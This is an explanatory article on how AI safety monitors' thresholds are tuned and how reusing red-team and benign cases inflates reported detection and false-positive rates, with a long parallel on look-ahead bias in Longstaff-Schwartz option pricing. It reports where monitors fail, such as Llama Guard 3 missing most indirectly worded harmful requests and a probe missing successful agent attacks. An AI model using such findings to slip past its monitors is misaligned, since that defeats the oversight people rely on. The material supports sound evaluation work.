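# Tuning and testing an AI safety monitor's threshold on the same red-team cases: how large the bias is and whether cross-validation removes it

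## What do a monitor's detection and false-positive rates measure, and where does tuning enter?

A safety monitor is a classifier that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions for danger and raises an alarm when a score exceeds a threshold. Developers usually summarise a monitor with two figures. The detection rate (also called recall or the true-positive rate) is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Both depend on the threshold, which is typically chosen after looking at how the monitor scores a set of test cases. If the published rates are then measured on the same cases, they tend to be better than the monitor will achieve on new ones. The same problem arose in option pricing when analysts fitted a rule for exercising an option to simulated price paths and then valued the option on those paths.

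### From a score to an alarm

Some monitors are text classifiers, language models that developers have fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Others are prompted models, general-purpose language models given the interaction and written instructions for judging it. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier that works on the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes while it processes text. The model computes them anyway, so a probe adds little computation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters that scores every token, or word fragment, as the model processes it (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). Developers also combine different kinds of monitor in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of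 the company's internal monitoring, with a model-based reviewer above them.

Some monitors have no threshold to tune. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) prompted Gemini models to judge requests, and the models returned a verdict directly. Alfano and colleagues instead asked their prompted models for a whole number from 0 to 100, which requires choosing a threshold to turn the score into a verdict.

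A probe produces thousands of scores in a long session, so the developer must also decide what counts as one case. Alfano and colleagues take the highest token score within each chunk of a conversation and flag the whole session if any chunk crosses the threshold, reasoning that a single false flag can interrupt otherwise harmless work. A false-positive rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which unit it counts. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per item becomes 40.1% per task if each task contains ten independent items.

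Gao raises an alarm only when the score is strictly above the threshold, as do Kramár and colleagues, whereas Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also count a score equal to the threshold as an alarm. The conventions give different results only when a score equals the threshold. Ties are common with monitors that give whole-number scores, and lowering the threshold slightly on such a monitor can flag many benign cases at once.

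The share of alarms that are false depends on how common attacks are, as well as on the two rates. Suppose one interaction in 10,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches 80% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. A million interactions then produce 80 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Developers therefore limit the false-positive rate to 1% or 0.1%, and the few highest benign scores matter so much in the analysis that follows for the same reason.

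The detection rate also depends on which attacks the developer counts as much as on the monitor. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness while keeping the intent the same. At one fixed threshold, the text classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the indirect versions and 94% of the blunt ones.

Many papers lead with a different number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn benign case. AUROC involves no threshold, so threshold tuning cannot inflate it, but it also doesn't measure how well a monitor works at any particular threshold. On a benchmark of attacks against tool-using agents, one of Gao's probes had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 cases with a successful attack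 at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a developer has *m* = 100 benign cases and *n* = 50 red-team cases, which are attacks that people or other models produced to test the system. The monitor gives each case a score between 0 and 1, and the developer wants a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Each benign case accounts for one percentage point of the false-positive rate, and each attack accounts for two points of the detection rate.

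The developer can set the threshold from the benign cases alone, by sorting their scores from highest to lowest and placing the threshold at the score of rank *r*. A case raises an alarm only if its score is strictly above the threshold. If no scores tie, exactly *r* − 1 of the *m* benign cases raise an alarm, so the false-positive rate on these cases is (*r* − 1)/*m*. With 100 benign cases, a 1% limit allows one alarm, which gives *r* = 2. If the three highest benign scores are 0.93, 0.88 and 0.81, the threshold is 0.88. If 40 of the 50 attacks score above it, the developer reports 80% detection at a 1% false-positive rate.

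Researchers commonly set a monitor's threshold by its false-positive rate on benign cases. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set thresholds so that their classifiers refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Karne's thresholds flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from the same collection. Gao defines the aim as the highest detection rate within a false-positive budget. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so the lowest threshold within budget meets this aim, and benign scores alone are enough to find it.

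A developer who cares more about missed attacks can set the threshold from the attack scores alone. To catch 90% of the 50 attacks, the developer sets it at the 46th-highest attack score, which leaves 45 above it. The developer then has no control over the false-positive rate, which is 5% if that score is 0.70 and five benign cases exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues do something like this in the first stage of a two-stage system, setting the threshold to flag the vast majority of their internal red-team examples. They can tolerate the false positives because a flag at that stage only sends the exchange to a second, more accurate classifier, which received about 10% of traffic.

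The developer can instead use every case and maximise a combined measure. The best known is Youden's J, which medical researchers have long used to choose cut-offs for diagnostic tests. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (2025) defines it as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which for a monitor is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. The developer tries every threshold and keeps the one with the largest J. In the running example, the threshold 0.88 gives 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79 and the threshold 0.70 gives 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Suppose the largest J is 0.86, at a threshold of 0.66, where 46 attacks and six benign cases raise alarms.

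| Rule | Cases that set the threshold | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false alarms | 100 benign | 0.88 | 80% | 1% |
| At least 90% detection | 50 attacks | 0.70 | 90% | 5% |
| Largest Youden's J | all 150 | 0.66 | 92% | 6% |

J gives a percentage point of detection the same weight as a percentage point of false alarms, which is an odd choice for a system whose traffic is almost all benign. Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on benign security questions that resemble attacks, where an occasional false alarm is tolerable.

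The rule the developer uses to set the threshold determines which figure tuning can distort. Under the false-alarm budget, the 1% false-positive rate is true by construction, because the developer chose the threshold to produce it. The 80% detection rate is an ordinary measurement of what a threshold of 0.88 catches, because the attacks were not used to set the threshold. Under a detection target, the 90% detection rate is true by construction and the false-positive rate is the ordinary measurement. With Youden's J, both figures come from cases that helped to set the threshold.

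### Three rates that go by one name

"A false-positive rate of 1%" can refer to three quantities, and reports do not always make clear which one they mean.

The developer measures the in-sample rate on the same cases used to set the threshold. In the running example it is 1 in 100. The new-case rate is what that threshold, fixed at 0.88, would produce on unlimited new cases from the same source. Nobody can observe it exactly, but a fresh sample from that source gives an unbiased estimate. The deployment rate is what the threshold produces on interactions in actual use, which may be quite unlike the test cases.

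Optimism is the expected gap between the in-sample rate and the new-case rate. It arises because the developer fits the threshold to the accidents of one sample. The second-highest of 100 benign scores is 0.88, but another 100 cases from the same source would have given a different value. Optimism is an average over many repetitions with fresh samples, so a particular threshold may still do better on new cases than on old ones. The effect can be sizeable in small samples. In simulated studies of 100 participants, *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (2024) found that tuned cut-offs overstated a questionnaire's sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average, relative to a fixed cut-off in the full database.

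The gap between the new-case rate and the deployment rate has a different cause, distribution shift, meaning the test cases and the deployment cases come from different sources. Adding more cases from the original test source does not narrow this gap.

Alfano and colleagues report figures that come close to showing all three rates for one monitor. They set the thresholds so that at most 5% of benign validation sessions raised an alarm, then kept them fixed. On test sessions from the same corpus, the false-alarm rate was 5.44%. With 3,454 benign test sessions, sampling error is about 0.4 points, so this result is not evidence that the validation rate was meaningfully optimistic. On 3,217 benign coding sessions from an outside collection, a stand-in for one kind of deployment, the rate was 0.56%, so the shift in data reduced false alarms in this case.

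Updating the language model under a monitor can also raise the monitor's false-positive rate. Shire and Kim replaced the language model with an updated version and kept the benign prompts, the probe and the threshold the same. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. The 1.01% did not have the optimistic bias that comes from tuning and testing on the same prompts, because they had repeatedly split the prompts into a part that set the threshold and a part that tested it.

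The deployment rate is also the hardest to measure, because real traffic arrives without labels. Cunningham and colleagues report that two systems with thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Some of those refusals were justified, so the figures are closer to an upper bound on false alarms than to a false-positive rate. Missed attacks are even harder to measure, because they leave no alarm to review. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how often its monitoring misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic.

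### Measuring on cases that did not set the threshold

The standard way to avoid optimistic estimates is held-out evaluation, which means choosing the threshold on one set of cases and measuring its rates on another. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden triggers in language models, set its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on half of a benign set (100 samples, for instance) and tested it on the other half. The nominal false-positive rate was 5% and the measured rates ranged from 5% to 8%, though with about 100 test cases, 8% is hard to distinguish from 5%.

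A held-out test set does not always come from the same source as the validation set. Kramár and colleagues deliberately drew the two from different distributions, so that they would not tune the threshold to the kind of data on which they tested it. This makes the test harder, but the gap between validation and test error then combines the optimism from tuning on the validation set with the effect of the distribution shift, and the two error figures alone cannot separate them.

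When there are few cases, holding some out can leave too few to set the threshold well. If the developer in the running example splits everything in half, 50 benign cases remain to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. One false alarm among 50 is already 2%, so none is allowed, and the threshold has to rise to the highest benign score in that half. This shortage makes it tempting to reuse cases. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) keeps a test set but uses no separate validation set in its main results, because someone with only a handful of real misalignment examples could not spare any. In one comparison of two-stage systems, Kramár and colleagues swept thresholds directly on the test data and judged this unproblematic because they were varying only one parameter. Whether varying one parameter is unproblematic depends on how many cases there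 are and how far into the tail of the scores the threshold sits.

Cross-fitting lets a developer use every case for both tuning and testing, without testing any case against a threshold it helped set. The developer divides the 100 benign cases and 50 attacks into, say, five parts, each with 20 benign cases and 10 attacks. For each part, the developer chooses a threshold by the usual rule on the other four, applies it to the part left out, and records the alarms. After five rounds, every case has been tested once, and the pooled results give the two rates. The five thresholds will usually differ a little from one another and from the deployed threshold, which the developer normally sets using all 150 cases.

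In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part is a single case, so there are 150 rounds, each with a threshold chosen on the other 149 cases. Under the 1% budget, the 50 rounds that set aside an attack repeat the same threshold choice, 0.88, because all 100 benign scores stay in place.

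## How does Longstaff-Schwartz regression overvalue an option, and how does leaving each path out correct it?

Option pricing has its own version of leave-one-out evaluation. The analyst tunes a rule for when to exercise the option, instead of an alarm threshold, and may overestimate the option's price as a result. This problem is easier to study in finance because estimates for some options can be compared with the exact price, and because simulating more data takes far less work than finding new attacks on a monitor.

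### The choice between exercising and continuing

A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, and a put option gives the right to sell at that price. A put with a strike of $100 pays $20 if the holder exercises it when the asset trades at $80. The holder can exercise a European option only on its final date, an American option at any time up to that date, and a Bermudan option only on a fixed list of dates, such as the last day of each quarter.

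On each of those dates, the holder of a Bermudan option compares two amounts. The exercise value, *Z*, is what the option pays if exercised now. The continuation value, *C*, is the average payoff from keeping the option and exercising it as well as possible later, given the current stock price and anything else that affects the future. Both amounts are discounted to present value. The best rule is to exercise when *Z* is larger than *C*, so the option is worth the larger of the two on that date.

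*Z* is easy to calculate, but *C* depends on the decisions the holder will make on later dates, so analysts start from the final date and work backwards. For an option on one stock, they can do this almost exactly using a grid of possible prices. The work grows exponentially with the number of assets or other variables, and *A Stochastic Mesh Method for Pricing High-Dimensional American Options* (Broadie and Glasserman, 1997) puts the practical limit at about three variables. Simulation copes much better with many variables, but it generates prices forwards in time, and a single simulated path gives only one of the many futures that *C* averages over.

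### Fitting the exercise rule by regression

Longstaff and Schwartz (2001), in *Valuing American Options by Simulation*, estimated the continuation value by regression across paths. Reisinger, in *Stochastic Simulation*, a set of Oxford lecture slides, describes their algorithm as the one most used in practice. It has five steps:

1. Simulate *N* paths of the stock price, or of whatever variables the option depends on, from today to the final date.
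2. On the final date, credit each path with its payoff, or with zero if exercising would lose money.
3. Move back one exercise date. Regress the payoffs credited to the *N* paths on *M* functions of the state on this date, such as a constant, the stock price and its square. The fitted value for a path, *Ĉ*, is an estimate of its continuation value.
4. Wherever *Z* is larger than *Ĉ*, exercise, and replace the payoff credited to that path with *Z*. Every other path keeps the payoff it already has.
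5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 back to the first exercise date, then average the credited payoffs over the *N* paths.

*mlosp* (Ludkovski, 2022) works through the regression with only 20 paths, for a put with a strike of 40 and five exercise dates over half a year. On the fourth date, the regression on a constant, the stock price and its square gives a fitted continuation value of 4.67 at a stock price of 35. Exercising pays 5, or 4.90 discounted to the present, so the rule is to exercise. At a stock price of 40, the fitted value is 1.15 and exercising pays nothing, so the rule is to continue.

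Step 4 uses the fitted value only to decide whether to exercise. A path that continues keeps its own later payoff. In 1999, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proposed a variant that gives a continuing path the value *Ĉ* instead. Reisinger regards this variant as less accurate because the regression error then enters the value of every path that continues.

### Why the same paths give too high a value

Each path's later payoff helps to fit the curve that decides whether that path continues. Suppose the stock on one path crashes after the current date, so that a put on it pays a lot. That large payoff pulls the fitted curve up near the path's current state, which makes *Ĉ* more likely to exceed *Z*. If it does, the path continues and collects the large payoff. If the stock is instead about to recover, the low payoff pulls the curve down, and the rule is more likely to exercise before the put loses its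 value. A real holder could not do this, because it requires information from the same path's future. This is look-ahead bias, also called foresight bias.

The size of the bias follows from writing out what step 4 credits to a path. Let *Y* be the path's later payoff, and let *I* equal 1 if the rule continues (*Ĉ* ≥ *Z*) and 0 if it exercises. Then

credited value = *Z* + *I* × (*Y* − *Z*).

Now imagine repeating the whole simulation many times while holding this path's current state fixed. *Z* stays the same, while *Y* and *I* vary. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so if *p* is the probability that the rule continues,

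mean credited value = *pC* + (1 − *p*)*Z* + Cov(*I*, *Y*).

The terms *pC* + (1 − *p*)*Z* are a weighted average of the continuation and exercise values, so they can't exceed the larger of the two, which is the option's true value. Anything above that has to come from the covariance between the decision to continue and the path's own future payoff. This covariance is the look-ahead bias, and it is positive because a larger *Y* raises *Ĉ*. (Setting a monitor's threshold from benign scores creates a matching covariance, since an unusually high benign score raises the threshold that decides whether the same case counts as a false alarm.)

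The equation is exact on the last date before the option expires, when the mean of *Y* is *C*. On earlier dates, *Y* already reflects later decisions and any look-ahead bias in them, and each new regression adds more.

### The loss from an imperfect rule

The weighted average in the equation is also biased, but downward. Suppose continuing is worth 10, exercising is worth 9, and the fitted rule continues in 80% of repetitions. Without look-ahead bias, the mean value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, which is 0.2 below the true value of 10. Any rule that sometimes makes the wrong choice loses value in this way. Some mistakes come from noise in the regression, which more paths would reduce. Others come from the choice of functions, because a straight line cannot follow a curved boundary between exercising and continuing, however many paths it is fitted to.

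A price from the Longstaff-Schwartz algorithm therefore contains two errors of opposite sign, and the analyst can't tell in advance which is larger. Reisinger says the estimate tends to be low because the exercise rule is imperfect, but might be high because the algorithm uses the same paths to decide when to exercise and to value the option.

The usual remedy is held-out evaluation, in which the analyst fits the rule on one set of *N* simulated paths and values the option by applying the rule to *N* newly simulated paths. The fit did not use the new paths' payoffs, so at any given state *I* and *Y* are independent and the covariance is zero. Only the loss from the imperfect rule remains, which makes the estimate low on average. It is, however, an unbiased estimate of what a holder would earn by following that rule. A buyer can rely on this figure, but it is less useful to a seller, who has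 to allow for a buyer with a better rule.

### Bracketing the true price

An estimate that is low on average and one that is high on average can together bracket the true price. Broadie and Glasserman first built such a pair from random trees, in which each simulated state branches into several possible next states. *Enhanced Monte Carlo Estimates for American Option Prices* (Broadie, Glasserman and Jain, 1997) works through an example in which the stock is at 105.67 at one point in the tree, so a call with a strike of 100 pays 5.67 if the holder exercises. Three branches lead from that point to final payoffs of 12.66, 0 and 8.41.

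The high estimate uses all three branches both to choose and to value. Their average, after discounting, is 6.85. Since this exceeds 5.67, the choice is to continue and the estimate is 6.85. The low estimate reserves one branch, makes the choice from the other two, and if the choice is to continue, credits the payoff on the reserved branch. It does this with each branch in turn:

| Reserved payoff | Discounted average of the other two | Choice | Value credited |
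|---|---|---|---|
| 12.66 | 4.10 | exercise | 5.67 |
| 0 | 10.27 | continue | 0 |
| 8.41 | 6.17 | continue | 8.20 |

The last column averages 4.62. This is leave-one-out evaluation on three data points. Reserving the best branch makes continuing look poor, so the low estimate uses the exercise value instead of that branch's 12.66. Continuing looks good when the worst branch is reserved, so the estimate includes that branch's 0.

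Only the final date remains at this point in the tree, so an exact formula can be used, and it gives a continuation value of 7.20. Both estimates are too low here. "High" and "low" describe their averages over many random trees, and either estimate can be too high or too low on a single tree.

The high estimate is too high on average because it takes the larger of the exercise value and a noisy number. Upward noise raises the estimate, but the exercise value limits how far downward noise can lower it. To get an interval, the analyst simulates many trees and uses the lower confidence limit of the low estimates and the upper confidence limit of the high ones as its ends. The interval contains the true price with at least the stated probability, and it narrows as the number of branches grows. Broadie and colleagues cite a proof that, under reasonable restrictions, no unbiased estimator of the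 price exists, so an interval is about the best result available.

Trees become unmanageable with many exercise dates because every date multiplies the number of branches. In Broadie and Glasserman's later mesh method, all the states on one date share the same simulated states on the next, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of dates. To get the method's low estimate, the analyst applies the exercise rule implied by the mesh to new paths simulated independently of it.

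The ordinary Longstaff-Schwartz price can fall below the true price, because the loss from an imperfect exercise rule may outweigh the look-ahead bias, so it cannot serve as an upper bound. Reisinger describes a valid upper bound that assumes the holder knows each path in full. That knowledge alone would normally make the option look far too valuable, so the method subtracts the winnings from a fair game played along the same path, where the expected gain is zero at every step. The highest payoff left after this subtraction, averaged over the paths, is never below the true price and equals it when the game is chosen ideally. Getting close to that ideal can take as many as 100 short extra simulations from each point on a path.

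### Leaving one path out

Using a second set of paths doubles the simulation work. The leave-one-out version of the algorithm (LOOLSM) needs only one set. For each path, it bases the exercise decision on a regression fitted to the other *N* − 1 paths, then values the path as usual.

A three-path example shows the effect. Each path's state is the stock price minus some reference level, and its premium, *Y* − *Z*, is the amount it gains by continuing instead of exercising. The paths have states −4, 0 and 2 and premiums −4, 4 and 1. The regression fits a straight line to these points, and the rule is to continue when the fitted premium is at least zero.

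| Path | State | Premium | Fitted premium, all paths | Fitted premium, path left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | −3 (exercise) | 10 (continue) |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 (continue) | −2/3 (exercise) |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 (continue) | 8 (continue) |

Path 2 is an outlier. When the regression includes all three paths, the fitted line equals 1 at path 2's state, so the rule continues and collects the premium of 4. When path 2 is left out, the line equals −2/3 there, so the rule exercises and gains nothing. The decision on path 1 also changes. With the full fit, the rule exercises and avoids a loss of 4, but with the leave-one-out fit it continues and takes the loss. The average gain over exercising everywhere is 5/3 with the full fit and −1 with leave-one-out.

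The −1 is worse than the result of exercising on every path. Leaving a path out removes the benefit of its own future payoff, but doesn't improve a rule fitted to two points.

An analyst does not need to run *N* separate regressions to get these values. The leverage of a path, *h*, is the amount by which its own fitted value rises when its payoff rises by 1. Suppose that the payoff on one path happened to equal its leave-one-out prediction, *Ĉ*₋. That point would lie exactly on the line fitted to the others, so adding it would not move the line, and its fitted value would also be *Ĉ*₋. Its actual payoff differs from this by *Y* − *Ĉ*₋, and the fitted value therefore differs by *h* times as much:

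*Ĉ* = *Ĉ*₋ + *h*(*Y* − *Ĉ*₋).

Solving for the leave-one-out value gives

*Ĉ*₋ = *Ĉ* − *h*(*Y* − *Ĉ*)/(1 − *h*).

The same formula holds for premiums. Path 2 has a leverage of 5/14, a fitted premium of 1 and an actual premium of 4, so its leave-one-out value is 1 − (5/14 × 3)/(9/14) = −2/3, as in the table. Every number in this calculation comes from the single full regression.

Leverage is high for a path whose state lies far from the rest. Path 1, at −4, has a leverage of 13/14, and path 3 has 10/14. The three paths' leverages add up to 2, the number of functions in the regression (a constant and a slope). In general, the leverages in an ordinary least-squares regression sum to the number of functions, *M*, so the average leverage is *M*/*N*.

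The formula also works for other regressions whose fitted values are weighted sums of the payoffs, such as ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. In ridge regression the leverages sum to less than *M*, so the look-ahead bias should be smaller, but shrinkage alone doesn't remove it.

With several exercise dates, leaving a path out only approximates using fresh paths. The payoff on path 2 can affect the decision on path 3 at a later date, and that decision changes the payoff path 3 contributes when the algorithm fits path 2's rule for an earlier date. Path 2 therefore still has some indirect influence on its own rule. The test results below suggest the effect is small.

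### How the bias shrinks as paths are added

Leverage also explains how the bias depends on the size of the simulation. From the formula, a path continues under the full fit and exercises under leave-one-out when

0 ≤ *Ĉ* − *Z* < *h*(*Y* − *Z*).

For path 2 this condition is 0 ≤ 1 < 20/14. The reverse condition applies to paths such as path 1, where the decision changes from exercising to continuing. In both cases the fitted value must differ from the exercise value by no more than a margin proportional to *h*. Doubling *N* halves the average leverage, so roughly half as many paths fall within the margin. The amount at stake on each path, *Y* − *Z*, stays about the same. The total bias should therefore be roughly proportional to *M*/*N*.

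The LOOLSM paper proves a weaker result. It measures look-ahead bias as the ordinary price minus the leave-one-out price and shows that, for any ε > 0, there is a constant *r* such that the expected bias is at most ε + *rM*/*N*. The proof assumes that payoffs have finite variance and that the exercise and continuation values are almost never exactly equal. The theorem limits the size of the bias but does not prove that the bias is linear in *M*/*N*.

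Simulations support a linear relationship between the bias and *M*/*N*. The developers divided 7.2 million paths into groups of *N*, with *N* between 5,000 and 360,000, and also varied the number of functions, *M*. For a put on one stock and an option on the better of two stocks, the bias was close to linear in *M*/*N*, whichever *M* they used. For an option on a basket of four stocks, the bias again depended on *M*/*N* alone, but it was clearly linear only when the ratio was very small.

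### How large the bias is in practice

The same researchers compared three prices for each option: the ordinary price from one set of paths, the price from applying the rule to a second set, and the leave-one-out price. The table gives each price's average error against the exact price over 100 simulations of 40,000 paths.

| Option | *M* | Exact price | Same paths | Second set | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
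| Put on one stock, strike 100 | 5 | 6.585 | −0.001 | −0.003 | −0.003 |
| Better of two stocks, both starting at 110 | 11 | 21.345 | −0.040 | −0.062 | −0.059 |
| Basket of four stocks, strike 100 | 16 | 28.007 | +0.235 | −0.117 | −0.109 |

Look-ahead bias hardly matters for the put. The ordinary price exceeds the leave-one-out price by 0.0024, which is less than 0.04% of the option's value, while the price from a single simulation varies by about 0.020 from run to run. Leave-one-out estimates the bias more precisely than a second set of paths does, because the second set adds its own random noise. The standard deviation across simulations was 0.0014 for the leave-one-out estimate and 0.0072 for the estimate from the second set.

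The option on the better of two stocks has a larger look-ahead bias, about 0.02, yet the ordinary price is still too low. The option's exercise boundary is strongly curved, and approximating it with simple functions lowers the price by more than the bias raises it. Removing the look-ahead bias moves the price further from the true value, because the two errors had been partly cancelling.

The basket option's four stocks pay no dividends, so the best policy is never to exercise early, and the option is worth the same as a European one, whose exact price is 28.007. No exercise rule can earn more than that on average, but the ordinary algorithm's average price is 0.235 higher. Prices from single simulations have a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the average of 100 has a standard error of about 0.024, and the overvaluation is roughly ten times as large. Both corrected prices fall below the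 exact one, as they should when the exercise rule is imperfect, and they differ by only 0.008.

*M*/*N* is about three times as large for the basket as for the put, but the look-ahead bias is more than 100 times as large. The ratio indicates how fast the bias falls as the analyst adds paths to a given problem. Its initial size depends on the option, especially on how widely the later payoffs vary and how many paths pass close to the exercise boundary. The basket option runs for five years on volatile stocks, while the put runs for one year on a much less volatile stock.

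The last test used an interest-rate swap, a contract to exchange two streams of interest payments. One party could cancel the swap once a year for 20 years. The swap has no exact price. Prices are per 100 of face value, and each is an average over 200 simulations of 10,000 paths.

| *M* | Same paths | Second set | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.09 | 9.04 | 9.06 |
| 28 | 9.45 | 9.38 | 9.38 |
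| 32 | 9.48 | 9.39 | 9.39 |
| 66 | 9.53 | 9.40 | 9.36 |

Going from 11 functions to 28 improves the exercise rule and raises all three prices. Beyond 28, only the ordinary price keeps rising noticeably. Nearly all of that later increase is look-ahead bias, but an analyst who looked only at the ordinary price would attribute it to better exercise decisions.

This is also the example in which leave-one-out saves the most time. With the largest set of functions, the ordinary algorithm took 65.5 seconds, the version with a second set of paths took 131.0 and leave-one-out took 65.6. Simulating interest rates takes nearly all the time, and the leverage correction adds less than a tenth of a second.

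### Whether the bias is worth removing

Longstaff and Schwartz considered look-ahead bias negligible and used a put on a single stock to demonstrate it. The tests above support this for that kind of option. But their demonstration used four regressors for every 100,000 paths, the lowest ratio among the five examples in their article, so it was the least likely to reveal a problem. Reisinger likewise says that using a second set of paths makes quite a small difference in practice. The basket option is a counterexample, with a difference of 0.352, or more than 1% of the price.

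Fries (2005), in *Foresight Bias and Suboptimality Correction in Monte-Carlo Pricing of Options*, identifies situations in which a small bias can become large, such as an option with many exercise dates or a portfolio, where biases add up while random errors partly cancel. Suppose a bank prices 100 puts like the one above, each in its own simulation. The random errors of about 0.020 combine to about 0.20, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The biases of 0.0024 add up to 0.24, so the portfolio's bias is larger than its noise, although each put's bias is only about an eighth of its noise.

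Splitting a simulation across several computers causes a similar problem. If each of ten computers fits its own rule on a tenth of the paths, *M*/*N* is ten times as large on each. Averaging the ten prices reduces the noise but not the bias.

Fries's own remedy is to estimate the bias with a formula and subtract it. The formula treats the bias as the value of an option on the simulation error. The estimated continuation value is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and taking the larger of that estimate and the exercise value turns these errors into an average gain. In Fries's tests, the correction was faster than simulating a second set of paths and gave similar results. Fries also derived a correction for the loss from an imperfect exercise rule, and the two corrections together removed the systematic error even with very few paths.

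The LOOLSM paper disputes Fries's definition of the bias. Fries uses the covariance between the decision to continue and the fitted value, Cov(*I*, *Ĉ*), while the paper uses the covariance between that decision and the path's actual later payoff, Cov(*I*, *Y*). It argues that Fries's version applies to an algorithm that credits continuing paths with the fitted value, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's does, and is inconsistent with Longstaff-Schwartz, which credits them with the actual payoff.

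They are right about which quantity the Longstaff-Schwartz algorithm averages, but the two covariances can still be equal. This happens on the last date before expiry if the functions can reproduce the true continuation values and payoffs scatter normally around them, with the same variance at every state. The regression residual *Y* − *Ĉ* is then independent of *Ĉ*, and so of the decision, and contributes nothing to the covariance. Real option payoffs don't meet these conditions. A put can't pay less than zero, and its payoff varies much more at some stock prices than at others, so the two definitions will generally give somewhat different corrections.

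## How much does tuning a threshold improve the reported rates?

When a developer sets the threshold from benign scores alone, a short formula gives the average optimism in the false-positive rate for any monitor. The look-ahead bias in an option price is harder to calculate because it depends on the payoffs and the exercise boundary, so an analyst has to run simulations to find its size.

### Optimism under a false-alarm budget

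In the running example, the threshold is the second-highest of 100 benign scores. Another benign case from the same source raises an alarm if it scores above that threshold, which means it ranks first or second among all 101 scores.

If the 101 scores are independent draws from one source and no two tie, the new case is equally likely to have any rank. Its chance of ranking first or second is 2/101, or 1.98%. The developer counts one alarm among the original 100 cases and reports 1%.

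The same argument works for any number of benign cases *m* and any rank *r*:

reported false-positive rate = (*r* − 1)/*m*

expected rate on new cases = *r*/(*m* + 1)

optimism = (*m* + 1 − *r*)/(*m*(*m* + 1))

The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds whether their distribution is normal or very lopsided. If some scores tie, each of the two rates is at most the value its formula gives.

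For a small budget, the optimism is close to 1/*m*, the weight of a single benign case. In the example, that case scored 0.88 and can't raise an alarm, because its own score is the threshold.

Any threshold from 0.88 up to just below 0.93, the highest benign score, would flag exactly one of the 100 benign cases. The developer picks 0.88 because the lowest threshold catches the most attacks. A threshold just below 0.93 would also give a reported rate of 1%, but its expected rate on new cases would be 1/101, or 0.99%. The optimism therefore comes entirely from setting the threshold at the bottom of the gap between the two benign scores.

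| Benign cases, *m* | Rank, *r* | Reported rate | Expected rate on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5% | 5.94% |
| 100 | 2 | 1% | 1.98% |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1% | 1.10% |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1% | 1.01% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.20% |
| 10,000 | 11 | 0.1% | 0.11% |

The relative error depends on how many false alarms the developer allows on the benign set. If one is allowed, the expected rate is about twice the reported rate, whether that one alarm is 1% of 100 cases or 0.1% of 1,000. If 100 are allowed, the expected rate is only about 1% higher than the reported one. Karne's thresholds flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts, which is 100 alarms, so the reported rate is too low by about 0.01 percentage points. A developer who allows no alarms on 50 benign cases reports a rate of zero but should expect 1/51, or 1.96%.

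Over a million interactions in use, nearly all of them benign, doubling the false-positive rate means about 19,800 false alarms instead of 10,000.

These are averages over possible sets of benign cases. With *m* = 100 and *r* = 2, the chosen threshold's true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, and it is 1% or lower in about a quarter of sets. The same ranking argument also gives confidence bounds on the true rate. A developer can remove the average error without collecting new data by reporting *r*/(*m* + 1) instead of (*r* − 1)/*m*.

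### The detection rate reported beside it

If the developer tunes the threshold only on benign cases, the detection rate is still unbiased, but the false-positive rate reported with it is too low.

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution, and attack scores follow another with the same standard deviation and a mean two standard deviations higher. A threshold with a true false-positive rate of 1% is 2.33 standard deviations above the benign mean and catches 37% of attacks. A threshold with a true false-positive rate of 1.98% is 2.06 standard deviations above the benign mean and catches 48%. If the report gives 48% detection at a 1% false-positive rate, it combines figures that this monitor can achieve only at different thresholds.

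Averaged over all possible sets of 100 benign cases, the reported detection rate is about 44%, slightly less than 48%. The average is lower because detection rises steeply at first as the false-positive rate increases and then more slowly, so thresholds that land too high lose more detection than thresholds that land too low gain. The average is still seven points more than the monitor achieves at a true false-positive rate of 1%.

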